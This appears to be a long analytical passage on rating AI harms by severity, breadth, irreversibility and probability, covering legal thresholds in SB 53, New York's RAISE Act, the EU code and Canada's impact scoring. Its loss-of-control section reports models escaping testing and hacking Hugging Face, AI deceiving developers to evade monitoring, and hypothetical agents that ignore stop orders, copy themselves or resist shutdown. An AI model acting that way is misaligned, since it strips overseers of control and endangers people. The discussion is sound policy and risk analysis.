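| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | A dark age | Ageing |
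| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

Permanence affects a risk's position on both axes of the grid, although the grid has no separate axis for irreversibility. On the severity axis, "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Scope includes future generations, so an irreversible loss also gets a wider scope. This is why the loss of one Picasso, which hardly anyone would notice, is in the same row as human extinction. A scheme that adds a separate irreversibility rating would have to remove permanence from severity and scope to avoid counting it up to three times.

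How much worse the bottom right-hand corner is than its neighbours depends on ethical assumptions. Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because killing everyone would also end a history that might last another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on Earth throughout that time, there would be about 10<sup>16</sup> more lives, over a million times the present population.

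That figure matters only to someone who thinks the value of lives adds up and future lives count as much as present ones. Bostrom presents both as simplifying assumptions. Scanlon rejects such sums, but a follower of his could still think extinction a terrible harm to eight billion people without thinking it a million times worse than that.

### A single line from individual to existential

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces Bostrom's grid but arranges AI risks along a single line. Individual and local risks, such as a self-driving car crash or the failure of one city's traffic system, are at one end. Catastrophic risks come next and affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but humanity can eventually recover. Existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential, are at the other end. Grey and Segerie classify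 causes separately, as misuse by people, misalignment of the AI system, or the systemic effects of building AI into society.

The line is easier to use than a grid of 15 cells, but its criterion changes partway along. The step from local to catastrophic depends mainly on the number of people affected, while the step from catastrophic to existential depends on whether recovery is possible. Suppose a pathogen designed with AI wipes out an island people of 50,000, along with their language. Bostrom's grid would place this with genocide, as a local but crushing harm. The line would place it with the traffic failure, as a local risk.

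The levels also leave a large gap between local harms, which Grey and Segerie describe as reaching up to hundreds of thousands of people, and catastrophic ones, which start at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. One of their examples of a catastrophic risk, a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, would fall below that threshold in most countries.

Nobody can be sure in advance which disasters humanity would recover from. An essay published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving argues that an extreme disaster could damage the culture and institutions that progress depends on, leaving survivors more exposed to later disasters. Its author believes that, for almost every global threat, disasters that kill a large share of humanity endanger the long-term future at least about as much as extinction events do. If this one person's judgement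 is right, a rater who records only the chance of extinction would miss at least about half of the long-term risk.

### How an average hides the tail

Unlikely but extreme outcomes form the tail of a probability distribution. An average can hide them, because two experts can give a risk the same mean score even if only one of them thinks catastrophe is possible.

Reporting the spread of the scores doesn't always help. Their standard deviation distinguishes the top two risks in this table but not the bottom two.

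| Probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on level 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% on level 1, 50% on level 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% on level 1, 50% on level 3 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 25% on level 1, 67% on level 2, 8% on level 5 | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Part of the problem is that numbering the levels 1 to 5 treats the steps between them as equal. Suppose level 1 means no deaths, level 3 means 50 deaths and level 5 means a million. The risk certain to score 3 then has an expected toll of 50, while the risk split evenly between 1 and 5 has an expected toll of 500,000. Both risks average level 3, but averaging deaths instead of levels shows how much the worst outcome adds to the second.

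An average of deaths has the opposite weakness, because a guess about the probability of an extreme outcome can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) lists probability multiplied by consequence as one of four common meanings of "risk". In its example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. An insurer could check both numbers against records of many claims, but no such records exist for human extinction. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 80,000, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives 800,000, but hardly any evidence could show which estimate is closer.

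A rating should therefore include the full distribution or, at least, a separate figure for the tail. Because the top level of a scale often has no upper limit, several tail figures are better than one. A rater could give the chance of more than 100 deaths, more than a million, more than 100 million, and extinction. Flood planners similarly estimate the yearly chance that a river will rise above each of several heights.

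Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, points out that an analysis showing a tiny chance of disaster may itself be wrong, and that most of the risk may lie in that possibility. A rater who enters zero for the top level is therefore assuming that the analysis can't be wrong. Suppose a safety team calculates a one-in-a-million chance that a model will cause mass deaths. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of mass deaths if it does, the possible flaw adds another ten in a million, making the total about 11 times the team's figure.

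Regulators don't always ask for this much detail. The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the code, a company may express a risk estimate as a probability distribution or just as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical".

### Where laws and companies draw the line

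California's law on the most powerful AI models, known as SB 53, puts numbers on catastrophe. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

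- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York now uses the same definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds only that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. The governor signed this amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Older summaries may still give the earlier threshold of 100 deaths, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) does. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier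 models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators halved that number but kept the $1 billion damage threshold, which raised the damage equivalent to one victim from about $10 million to about $20 million.

The same word can describe harms of very different sizes.

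| Source | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Expert survey of 24 risk domains | Catastrophic level | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion |
| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 800 million affected | No figure |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

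An accident that kills 60 people would exceed California's threshold but rate only a 3, "substantial", in the survey. Neither is necessarily wrong, since a legislature is deciding when a company must start taking precautions and publishing its plans, and so has reason to set the threshold well below the worst imaginable case. But readers can't compare "catastrophic risks" across definitions. The state laws also put no number on probability, so a company has to judge for itself when a risk is "material".

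The EU AI Act has no numerical threshold for harm. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition includes breadth but doesn't mention irreversibility. The code of practice partly fills this gap by including "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics companies should consider when identifying systemic risks. Others are reach, speed and the ability to set off other risks.

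A definition without numbers can include harms that are hard to count, such as damage to democratic processes. But two companies can interpret "significant" differently, and the code lets each company set its own risk tiers, which it must define by what its models can do.

Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the potential harm is both severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that builds up over ten years and can be remedied therefore doesn't qualify, however many people it affects. This is reasonable for deciding what a company must prevent before a release, since people have time to respond to slow, repairable harms, but it assumes that they will notice the harm and act.

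Other companies' thresholds are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

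### Harms that build up slowly

California's threshold, like a severity scale for single incidents, can miss harm that is large only in total. One AI cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion of property exceeds the threshold, but 1,200 unconnected attacks that each destroy $1 million do not.

One practical argument for the single-incident rule is that without it, almost any widely used model might eventually pass the threshold through unrelated accidents, and the law would no longer apply only to disasters. Reporting deadlines also work best for events with a clear date, which a gradual loss of trust in elections lacks. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours.

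But the result under this rule depends on what counts as one incident, as it does for severity ratings in incident databases. Because a legal duty is at stake, a company's lawyers would surely argue that a case like the Dutch benefits scandal was thousands of separate incidents.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more intelligent than people, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems that society depends on, until a triggering event, which can be modest, causes an irreversible collapse.

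Years of AI scams might lead people to ignore messages from their bank, while faked recordings lead them to distrust officials. A short outage at one bank could then start a panic that spreads to other banks and countries because nobody believes the finance minister's reassurances. Someone rating each incident separately would give the scams and the recordings low scores, and would probably blame the collapse on the outage.

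Kasirzadeh thinks the usual discussion of existential risk neglects gradual catastrophes. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Bostrom's grid doesn't require such an event. His 2002 paper includes a class of existential risks called "whimpers", in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value. Grey and Segerie also include slow routes, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI.

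The accumulative hypothesis rests on reasoning about how complex systems fail, since nobody has seen AI cause a gradual collapse. Disruptions also don't simply add up, because societies recover between shocks. Banks, for instance, tighten their checks after a wave of fraud. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. But nobody has seen a decisive AI catastrophe either, so the lack of precedent is no reason for a rating scheme to include only sudden catastrophes.

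Rating the accumulated total, as with the voice-cloning scams, captures only part of a slow harm like this. Raters also need to note whether the harm makes others more likely, which companies should consider under the EU code's heading "compounding or cascading". A law could apply its threshold to a year's total as well as to a single incident, although AI's share would again be hard to establish.

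### Can the axes include loss of control?

The EU code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing that ability can lead to harm, whereas "physical injury" and "financial loss" are harms themselves.

Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and spends ten minutes renaming a law firm's files before an engineer cuts off its access. Now suppose another agent copies itself to servers nobody can find and keeps attacking a country's power grid in winter. People have lost control in both cases, so "loss of control" can't have a severity rating of its own. The ratings have to describe the damage, which is a wasted morning for the law firm and deaths in unheated homes for the country.

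SB 53 takes this approach in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes evading control as one possible cause and applies the same casualty and damage thresholds to every cause. Its reporting rules are stricter. Developers must report any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

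Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. A record of this incident that listed only the damage to Hugging Face would leave out the models' escape, which is the more useful warning about future models.

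Loss of control can itself be irreversible. A developer might regain control within minutes by switching off a server, or never regain it if copies of the model are running on unknown machines. Whether the developer can regain control needs a separate rating from whether anyone can undo the damage, as does whether the developer can withdraw a deployed system.

Humanity's loss of control may also be a harm in itself. Grey and Segerie count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk, and Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy includes harm to autonomy. Suppose AI systems permanently took over every important decision but kept everyone healthy and well fed. The loss of control would be as widespread and irreversible as possible, but people would disagree about its severity, because some value governing themselves for its own sake and others care mainly about how well their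 lives go.

These ratings can't be applied to a scenario that nobody has listed, and a taxonomy based only on past incidents will omit kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and that their frameworks tended to cover a few set categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks. They also judged the companies' measures against loss of control far less developed than they should be.

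The EU code partly addresses both problems. Every company that signs it must examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks, taking into account characteristics such as reach and irreversibility. The code thus comes close to having both new categories and new axes, although the final estimate each company must produce covers only probability and severity.

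### Are the existing societal categories enough?

A defender of harm-type taxonomies could reply that these taxonomies need no new category. No matter how an AI system escapes human control, its victims will die, lose money, lose their rights or lose their say in government, and the existing categories already cover all of these. Abercrombie and colleagues even define "loss of life" to include extinction.

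This reply has some support from Kasirzadeh, who argues that familiar social risks, including manipulation, misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and job loss, could build up into an existential catastrophe. In her view, researchers usually separate social from existential risks by how far the harm reaches and whether people can recover from it, and pay too little attention to how one might grow into the other. A separate category for existential risk could worsen this neglect if one team worked on today's harms and another on extinction, and neither studied the connection. But Kasirzadeh doesn't say that existing taxonomies are enough, or rule out the decisive route.

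The reply is right about injuries, since a rater could count the same deaths twice if "loss of control" were listed beside "loss of life". It is less convincing about prevention. A triage system that underestimates some patients' symptoms and an AI system that resists being shut down could both cause deaths, and these would all count as physical harm in a taxonomy organized by type of harm. An audit of the hospital's data might prevent the deaths from triage, but it would not prevent those caused by the system that resists shutdown.

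Loss of control therefore fits better in a separate field for causes. The AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy and Grey and Segerie's scheme already do something similar. A taxonomy can then keep its list of injuries and use the magnitude axes to rate the damage in each scenario.

The "loss of control" label would need a stricter definition than the one in the EU code. An engineer who has to click "stop" twice on a frozen program has, in a sense, lost the ability to shut it down reliably. If raters apply the label to every such fault, the serious cases will be hard to find. One possible test is whether the system took steps to prevent someone with authority over it from trying to stop it, or kept acting after they had tried.

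## Turning several ratings into one order of priority

A company with one repair team can't fix every fault at once, so it has to decide which harms to address first. Ratings for severity, breadth and irreversibility often don't settle the order, because one harm may be worse for each victim while another reaches more people. Several official documents list factors to consider when setting priorities, but few explain how to turn multiple ratings into one order.

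### What the official rules require

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are a voluntary standard for companies. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with all its effects on human rights at once should start with the most severe ones, or with those that a delay would make impossible to put right. Shift, a non-profit organisation that promotes the Principles, reproduces the official commentary on its page *PILLAR 2*. The commentary bases severity on an impact's "scale, scope and irremediable character". "Scale" means how grave the impact is, and the "most severe" impact is the one that rates highest on the three criteria taken together.

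The Principles don't explain how to combine the three. Suppose a delivery firm finds that its route-planning software makes 3,000 drivers skip their lunch breaks, and that false evidence from its dashboard cameras has put one driver in prison. The firm could justify ranking either impact as more severe, depending on how much weight it gives to breadth.

The clause about delay can settle some of these cases, because it treats irreversibility as a deadline. If the imprisoned driver has to appeal by Friday, the firm should work on his case first, even if it thinks the lost breaks are worse overall.

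The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds the probability of an impact, which Principle 24 doesn't mention. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors estimate the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm for each affected group.

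Adding probability to the ratings can change the order. Suppose a prison's software has a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping someone locked up for an extra year, and will almost certainly delay 500 family visits. Under Principle 24, the prison would deal with the risk of wrongful detention first. A team using HUDERIA would weigh severity against probability and could reasonably start with the visits.

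HUDERIA's definition of scope also covers more than the number of people affected. It includes how long the impacts last and whether those people are especially vulnerable, so a harm to 50 people over 20 years could have a wider scope than a harm to 500 people over a week.

The Council of Europe lets assessors choose whether to combine the four estimates with a formula, a grid known as a risk matrix, or a set of written rules. For human rights, its guidance suggests considering both grave harms to few people and slight harms to many, but it doesn't specify which should take priority. If a team concludes that a system is incompatible with human rights and abandons it, the team doesn't need to rank that system's harms.

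Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add a use of AI to the list of high-risk systems only if its risk is at least as great as that of systems already on the list. *Article 7*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists eleven criteria for this judgement. One combines the intensity of the harm with its potential to affect many people or to fall disproportionately on one group. Another is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The rest include how far people depend on the system, how much power its operator has over them and how large its benefits are.

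The criteria have no weights. If a proposed use would harm more people than a listed one but harm each less, the Commission has to decide for itself whether the risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the listed use.

Under the reversibility criterion, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This stops a company from arguing that violating someone's rights hardly matters because the company can correct the record afterwards. But the Commission may add only uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so the harm it assesses will rarely, if ever, count as easily reversible. Neither a benefit payment wrongly stopped for a week nor a permanent injury would qualify. The Commission can still treat the injury as harder to reverse, though the Act doesn't specify how much difference that should make.

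Article 7 applies from December 2027. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change these criteria.

### How Canada computes its score

Canada has gone further than the UN, the Council of Europe or the EU, because its method produces a number. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they use a system that makes or supports decisions about clients. The result is one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a document of proposed revisions, describes the levels like this:

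| Level | Size of the impact | Reversibility | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Easily reversible | Brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible | Short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse | Potentially ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible | Perpetual |

A reader might expect a system with irreversible effects to get Level IV. In fact, the level depends on a total score, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains in its current guidance. The calculation has three steps:

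1. The tool adds up the points from 65 questions about risk, to a maximum of 169. This is the raw score.
2. It adds up the points from 41 questions about safeguards, to a maximum of 77. If a project gets at least 80% of these, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. It converts the result to a percentage. Scores up to 25% give Level I, 26% to 50% Level II, 51% to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

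A single point for safeguards could determine whether a person must make the final decision on someone's claim. Suppose a project has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum, or Level III. With 61 points for safeguards, it stays at that level. With 62, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2024 revisions, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system at Level I or II can decide without direct human involvement.

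Reversibility and duration are only a small part of the raw score. They belong to a group of 20 questions about impact, which can contribute at most 52 of the 169 points, while the questions about data can contribute 55. A system with the maximum for impact and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. If it instead had the maximum for everything except impact, it would have 117 points, or 69%, which is Level III. Real projects are unlikely to reach either extreme, but these cases show that the score measures how risky a project looks in general, not just how bad its effects could be.

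Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, assesses a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefit so that officials can close cases where the payment is unlikely to change. The project scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I.

| Answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Impacts are reversible | 1 |
| Impacts are brief | 1 |
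| Little or no impact in each of five areas, such as health and rights | 5 |
| The system uses personal information | 4 |
| It combines data from several sources | 4 |
| It connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Other answers | 11 |

Connecting to other IT systems earned four times as many points as having reversible effects. If the effects had been permanent, with four points each for reversibility and duration, the total would have risen only to 36, which is 21% of the current maximum and would still be Level I today.

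The older questionnaire didn't award any points for the number of people affected. The department wrote in its project description that it handles about 300,000 recalculations a year, and that this rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic, but the score would have been the same with 300 recalculations a year. The current guidance lists a large number of clients as a reason to review an assessment more often, but not as a risk area.

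The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs officials who don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. An official who doesn't know whether a harm is reversible would therefore give the same answer as one who has checked and found that it is. Irreversible harms need the opposite default, because people can't correct the mistake later. It would be safer to make "unknown" a separate answer and require the department to find out before the system goes live.

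Like the thresholds in the expert survey, Canada's scores can at least be challenged, because departments have to publish their answers and the points are visible. The method is also meant for determining which safeguards a project needs, a narrower purpose than ranking harms. Questions about data are relevant to that purpose because a system that combines several databases can go wrong in more ways.

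### Three harms in four different orders

The choice of formula can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a government has three faulty AI systems and its experts rate the harm from each on scales from 1 to 5.

| Harm | What happens | Severity | Breadth | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A tax app's mistake leads to small fines for 40 million people, who can reclaim them with some effort | 2 | 5 | 2 |
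| B | A hospital's dosing software kills two patients | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | A benefits system wrongly cuts off 200,000 families for three months | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Experts could agree on all nine ratings and still disagree about which system to fix first.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratings | 20 | 25 | 36 | C, B, A |
| Add the ratings | 9 | 11 | 10 | B, C, A |
| Take the highest single rating | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B level, then C |
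| Call the top level 10 instead of 5, then multiply | 40 | 100 | 36 | B, A, C |

C comes first when the government multiplies the ratings, but falls to last if someone relabels the top level from 5 to 10. Nothing about the families or the patients has changed, and the new label is equally legitimate because the scales are ordinal and the levels stay in the same order. Adding the ratings has the same weakness. The sums are now 14 for A, 21 for B and 10 for C, so A and C swap places.

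Ranking by the highest single rating gives the same order after this change, since A and B would both get 10 and C would stay at 4. But the rule assumes that the top level of breadth is as bad as the top level of severity. It also ignores every rating except the highest, so a disaster with a 5 on every axis would tie with the tax fines.

Multiplying also produces odd ties. An irreversible harm that reaches everyone but that hardly anyone notices would rate 1 for severity and 5 for both breadth and irreversibility. The product is 25, the same as for the two deaths.

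### When adding or multiplying makes sense

Multiplication works when both numbers measure real quantities. If 40 million people each lose €20, the total loss is €800 million. But the ratings are only labels for quantities. Harm A has 20 million times as many victims as harm B, but its rating of 5 and B's rating of 1 make it look like five times as many.

Adding the ratings is correct on some scales. Suppose each level of breadth stands for ten times as many people as the level below, and each level of severity stands for a harm ten times as bad. Moving up one level on either scale then multiplies the total harm by ten, so adding the two levels puts harms in order of their total. Breadth is easy to define this way, but severity is harder because someone has to decide whether a death is ten times or a thousand times as bad as losing a leg. The method also assumes that small harms to many people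 add up, which Taurek and Scanlon deny.

A sum also contains weights, even when nobody has chosen any. Adding the ratings for A, B and C as they stand gives each axis a weight of 1. If the government keeps that weight for severity and irreversibility but changes the weight for breadth, the order changes:

| Weight for breadth | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | B, C, A |
| Between 1.33 and 1.5 | C, B, A |
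| Between 1.5 and 2 | C, A, B |
| Above 2 | A, C, B |

Any of the three can come first without an absurd choice of weights. A minister who cares about the number of voters affected might give breadth more than twice the weight of the other ratings, while a doctor might give it less. An unweighted sum is also a choice of weights, because it counts every rating equally, but the choice is harder to see.

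### What a risk matrix can and can't compare

Many organisations use a risk matrix, one of the options the Council of Europe mentions. It is a grid with levels of probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown by colour, so a likely and severe risk might fall in a red cell and an unlikely and slight one in a green cell. People using the grid don't need to do any arithmetic, but whoever set the priorities has already decided how to trade probability against severity.

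The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks often fall in the same cell, and a matrix can give the smaller of two risks a higher priority. Two users can also reach opposite ratings for the same pair because they interpret the levels differently.

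The most serious errors occur when probability and severity are negatively correlated, so that more likely hazards tend to be less severe. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Suppose, for example, that probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix rates anything above 0.5 as "high". A risk with one high rating gets medium priority, and a risk with none gets low priority.

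| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Priority in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent but slight | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Moderate on both | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |

The second risk has more than twice the expected loss but gets the lower priority, because neither of its values crosses the line.

This pattern is probably common with AI. Chatbots give slightly wrong answers every day but rarely help someone build a weapon. Breadth and severity show a similar pattern in harms A and B, so a grid with those two axes could fail in the same way.

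Cox's test uses expected loss as the true measure of a risk. Someone who rejects adding up harms this way, as Scanlon would for small harms to many people, needn't accept that a matrix is wrong whenever it departs from expected loss. But they should still worry about very different risks sharing a cell, and about two users giving the same risk opposite ratings. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements inside them. A matrix can still separate a likely disaster from an unlikely nuisance, but it is much less useful for the cases in between, where people most need help.

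### When two axes record the same fact

Adding or multiplying ratings counts permanence twice if severity already includes it. The hospital deaths rate 5 for both severity and irreversibility largely because death is permanent. If the government leaves irreversibility out, the products are 10 for A, 5 for B and 12 for C, so B comes last. The sums are 7, 6 and 7, so B is last again, although it came first when the government added all three ratings.

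Severity and irreversibility ratings can be correlated even if they describe different facts. A third factor, such as the use of AI in dangerous machinery, might often make harms both severe and irreversible. A rater can check for double counting by imagining that someone completely undoes the harm tomorrow. If the severity rating would fall sharply, it already includes permanence. By this test, the ratings of the deaths include permanence twice. The ratings of the three months without benefits do so much less, since the families would still have gone hungry if the government repaid every euro.

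Official methods don't always keep the axes separate. Canada's questionnaire scores both reversibility and duration, so a permanent impact can add points twice. HUDERIA includes duration under scope and has a separate variable for reversibility, so an assessor who adds the two can also count permanence twice.

Severity and breadth can describe how large a harm is, while irreversibility determines how soon someone has to act, as it does in the UN's clause about delay. The Council of Europe likewise recognises that a delay can make a harm less reversible. The dosing software could kill another patient tonight, so it should be dealt with before the fines, which the government can refund next month with little loss to anyone. Using irreversibility this way is better than dropping it, which would put two deaths below a set of refundable fines.

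Under this approach, irreversibility can also lower the priority of a repair. Nobody can help the two patients who have died, so the only reason to hurry is to protect future patients. If the hospital has already switched the software off, an urgent repair would save nobody. The families without benefits would then take priority, because their situation is still getting worse and the government can still improve it. A single irreversibility score, with higher always meaning more urgent, would not distinguish harm that has already happened from harm that might still happen.

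### A metric for ordered levels

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric that starts from a ranking of harms by severity rather than numerical scores, because people may agree on which harm is worse but not on how much worse. The paper demonstrates the metric on 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, each identifying a type of harm and a group that suffered it.

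The calculation for one harm category, such as physical harm, has four steps:

1. The user ranks the affected groups, such as workers or the general public, from the least to the most severe case.
2. The user works out what share of the category's annotations belongs to each group.
3. The user draws a curve that starts at zero. For each group in turn, it moves right by the group's share and up by one equal step, so that it ends at a height of 1.
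4. The area under the curve is the score. A higher score means a higher priority.

Suppose there are three groups, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from least to most severe.

| Group | Share | Average height of the curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least severe | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.083 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 3/6 | 0.150 |
| Most severe | 0.2 | 5/6 | 0.167 |

The areas add up to 0.4. If the shares are reversed, so that half of the annotations belong to the most severe group, the score is 0.6.

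The same result follows from a much simpler formula. Over the first group, the curve rises from 0 to one step, so its average height is half a step. Over the second it is one and a half steps, and so on. The area is therefore each group's share multiplied by its rank minus one half, added together and divided by the number of groups:

score = (mean rank − ½) ÷ number of groups

In the first example, the mean rank is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.7, and (1.7 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.4. In the reversed example, the mean rank is 2.3, which gives 0.6.

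So the metric is an average of ranks and, like the mean of ratings from 1 to 5, treats the levels as evenly spaced. Vei and colleagues say that the result depends only on the order of the levels, and a user who enters 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3 does get the same score. But this is because the method converts both sets of numbers to the same evenly spaced ranks, so it still assumes equal distances between levels, and the user can no longer change that assumption.

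That assumption can decide which category comes first. Suppose all of one category's annotations are in the middle severity group, while another category has 55% in the least severe group and 45% in the most severe. The mean ranks are 2 and 1.9, so the first category comes first. If harm in the most severe group were ten times as bad as harm in the least severe, and harm in the middle group twice as bad, the averages would be 2 and 5.05, and the second category would come first.

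The score usefully shows how high a category's harms are in the severity ranking on average. Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is, an idea they took from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. But the score does not measure concentration. A category where every annotation belongs to the least severe group is as concentrated as it could be, yet it gets the lowest possible score. An even spread across the groups always gives 0.5.

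The evidence that the metric works is also weaker than it seems. Vei and colleagues compare it with the Criticality Index, an older measure for ranking cyber risks, and treat the close match as support. If the index adds up the shares starting from the most severe group, which it must for their equation to hold, it equals (mean rank − 1) ÷ (number of groups − 1). Both measures are then the mean rank on slightly different scales. For the three groups, the index would be 0.35 where the newer metric gives 0.4, and 0.65 where it gives 0.6. The two would always agree, so the match can't show that either ranks harms well.

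A separate problem is that the ranks in the demonstration describe who suffers, not how badly. Artists and content creators have the lowest rank of nine groups and the general public has the highest, so an artist whose career ends would count for less than a member of the public who sees a misleading advert. Vei and colleagues stress that this ranking is only an illustration and that users can replace it. They also explain how to use incident ratings such as those in MIT's tracker, which would be a clear improvement because those levels describe how bad a harm was.

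Even with better ranks, the score leaves out breadth and irreversibility. The shares are based on the number of annotations, so an incident with three victims counts the same as one with three million. They also don't show how many annotations a category has, so a category with two incidents can outrank one with 2,000. The formula doesn't account for whether anyone could undo the harm. The metric ranked political and economic harms first in its test on real incidents, but that result can't show that they affect the most people or last the longest.

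### Comparisons that don't depend on the labels

Some comparisons hold whatever numbers people give to the levels. Suppose a fault in a radiotherapy system rates 5 for severity, 2 for breadth and 5 for irreversibility. It is at least as bad as harm B on every axis and worse on one, so it should come first under any reasonable rule. The same reasoning applies to shares of annotations. In the example with three groups, the reversed category has a larger share at the top level (50% against 20%) and at the top two levels together (80% against 50%), so it is the worse of the two however far apart the levels are.

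This method often gives no answer. If every combination of three ratings from 1 to 5 were equally common, it would settle about 42% of pairs, counting identical ratings as a tie. It settles none of the comparisons between A, B and C. But when it does give an answer, that answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary label, so the method is a sensible place to start.

For the remaining pairs, a written rule is easier to defend than a formula, because people can see what it assumes. A government could, for instance, put every fault likely to kill someone first and rank the rest by the number of people affected. This puts B first, then A, then C. Scanlon's followers would probably accept putting deaths first but not ranking the rest by numbers, since losing its income is much worse for a family than paying a small fine. Norcross's followers would reject putting deaths first, because they think enough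 smaller harms can outweigh a death.

Voorhoeve's middle position would produce another order. A small fine is too slight to compete with a death, so A would come after B however many people it affected. Three months without an income might be serious enough to compete, and then the 200,000 families could outweigh the two patients and C would come first. Multiplying the ratings gives the same order, but only by accident, since the result would change if someone gave the top level a different number.

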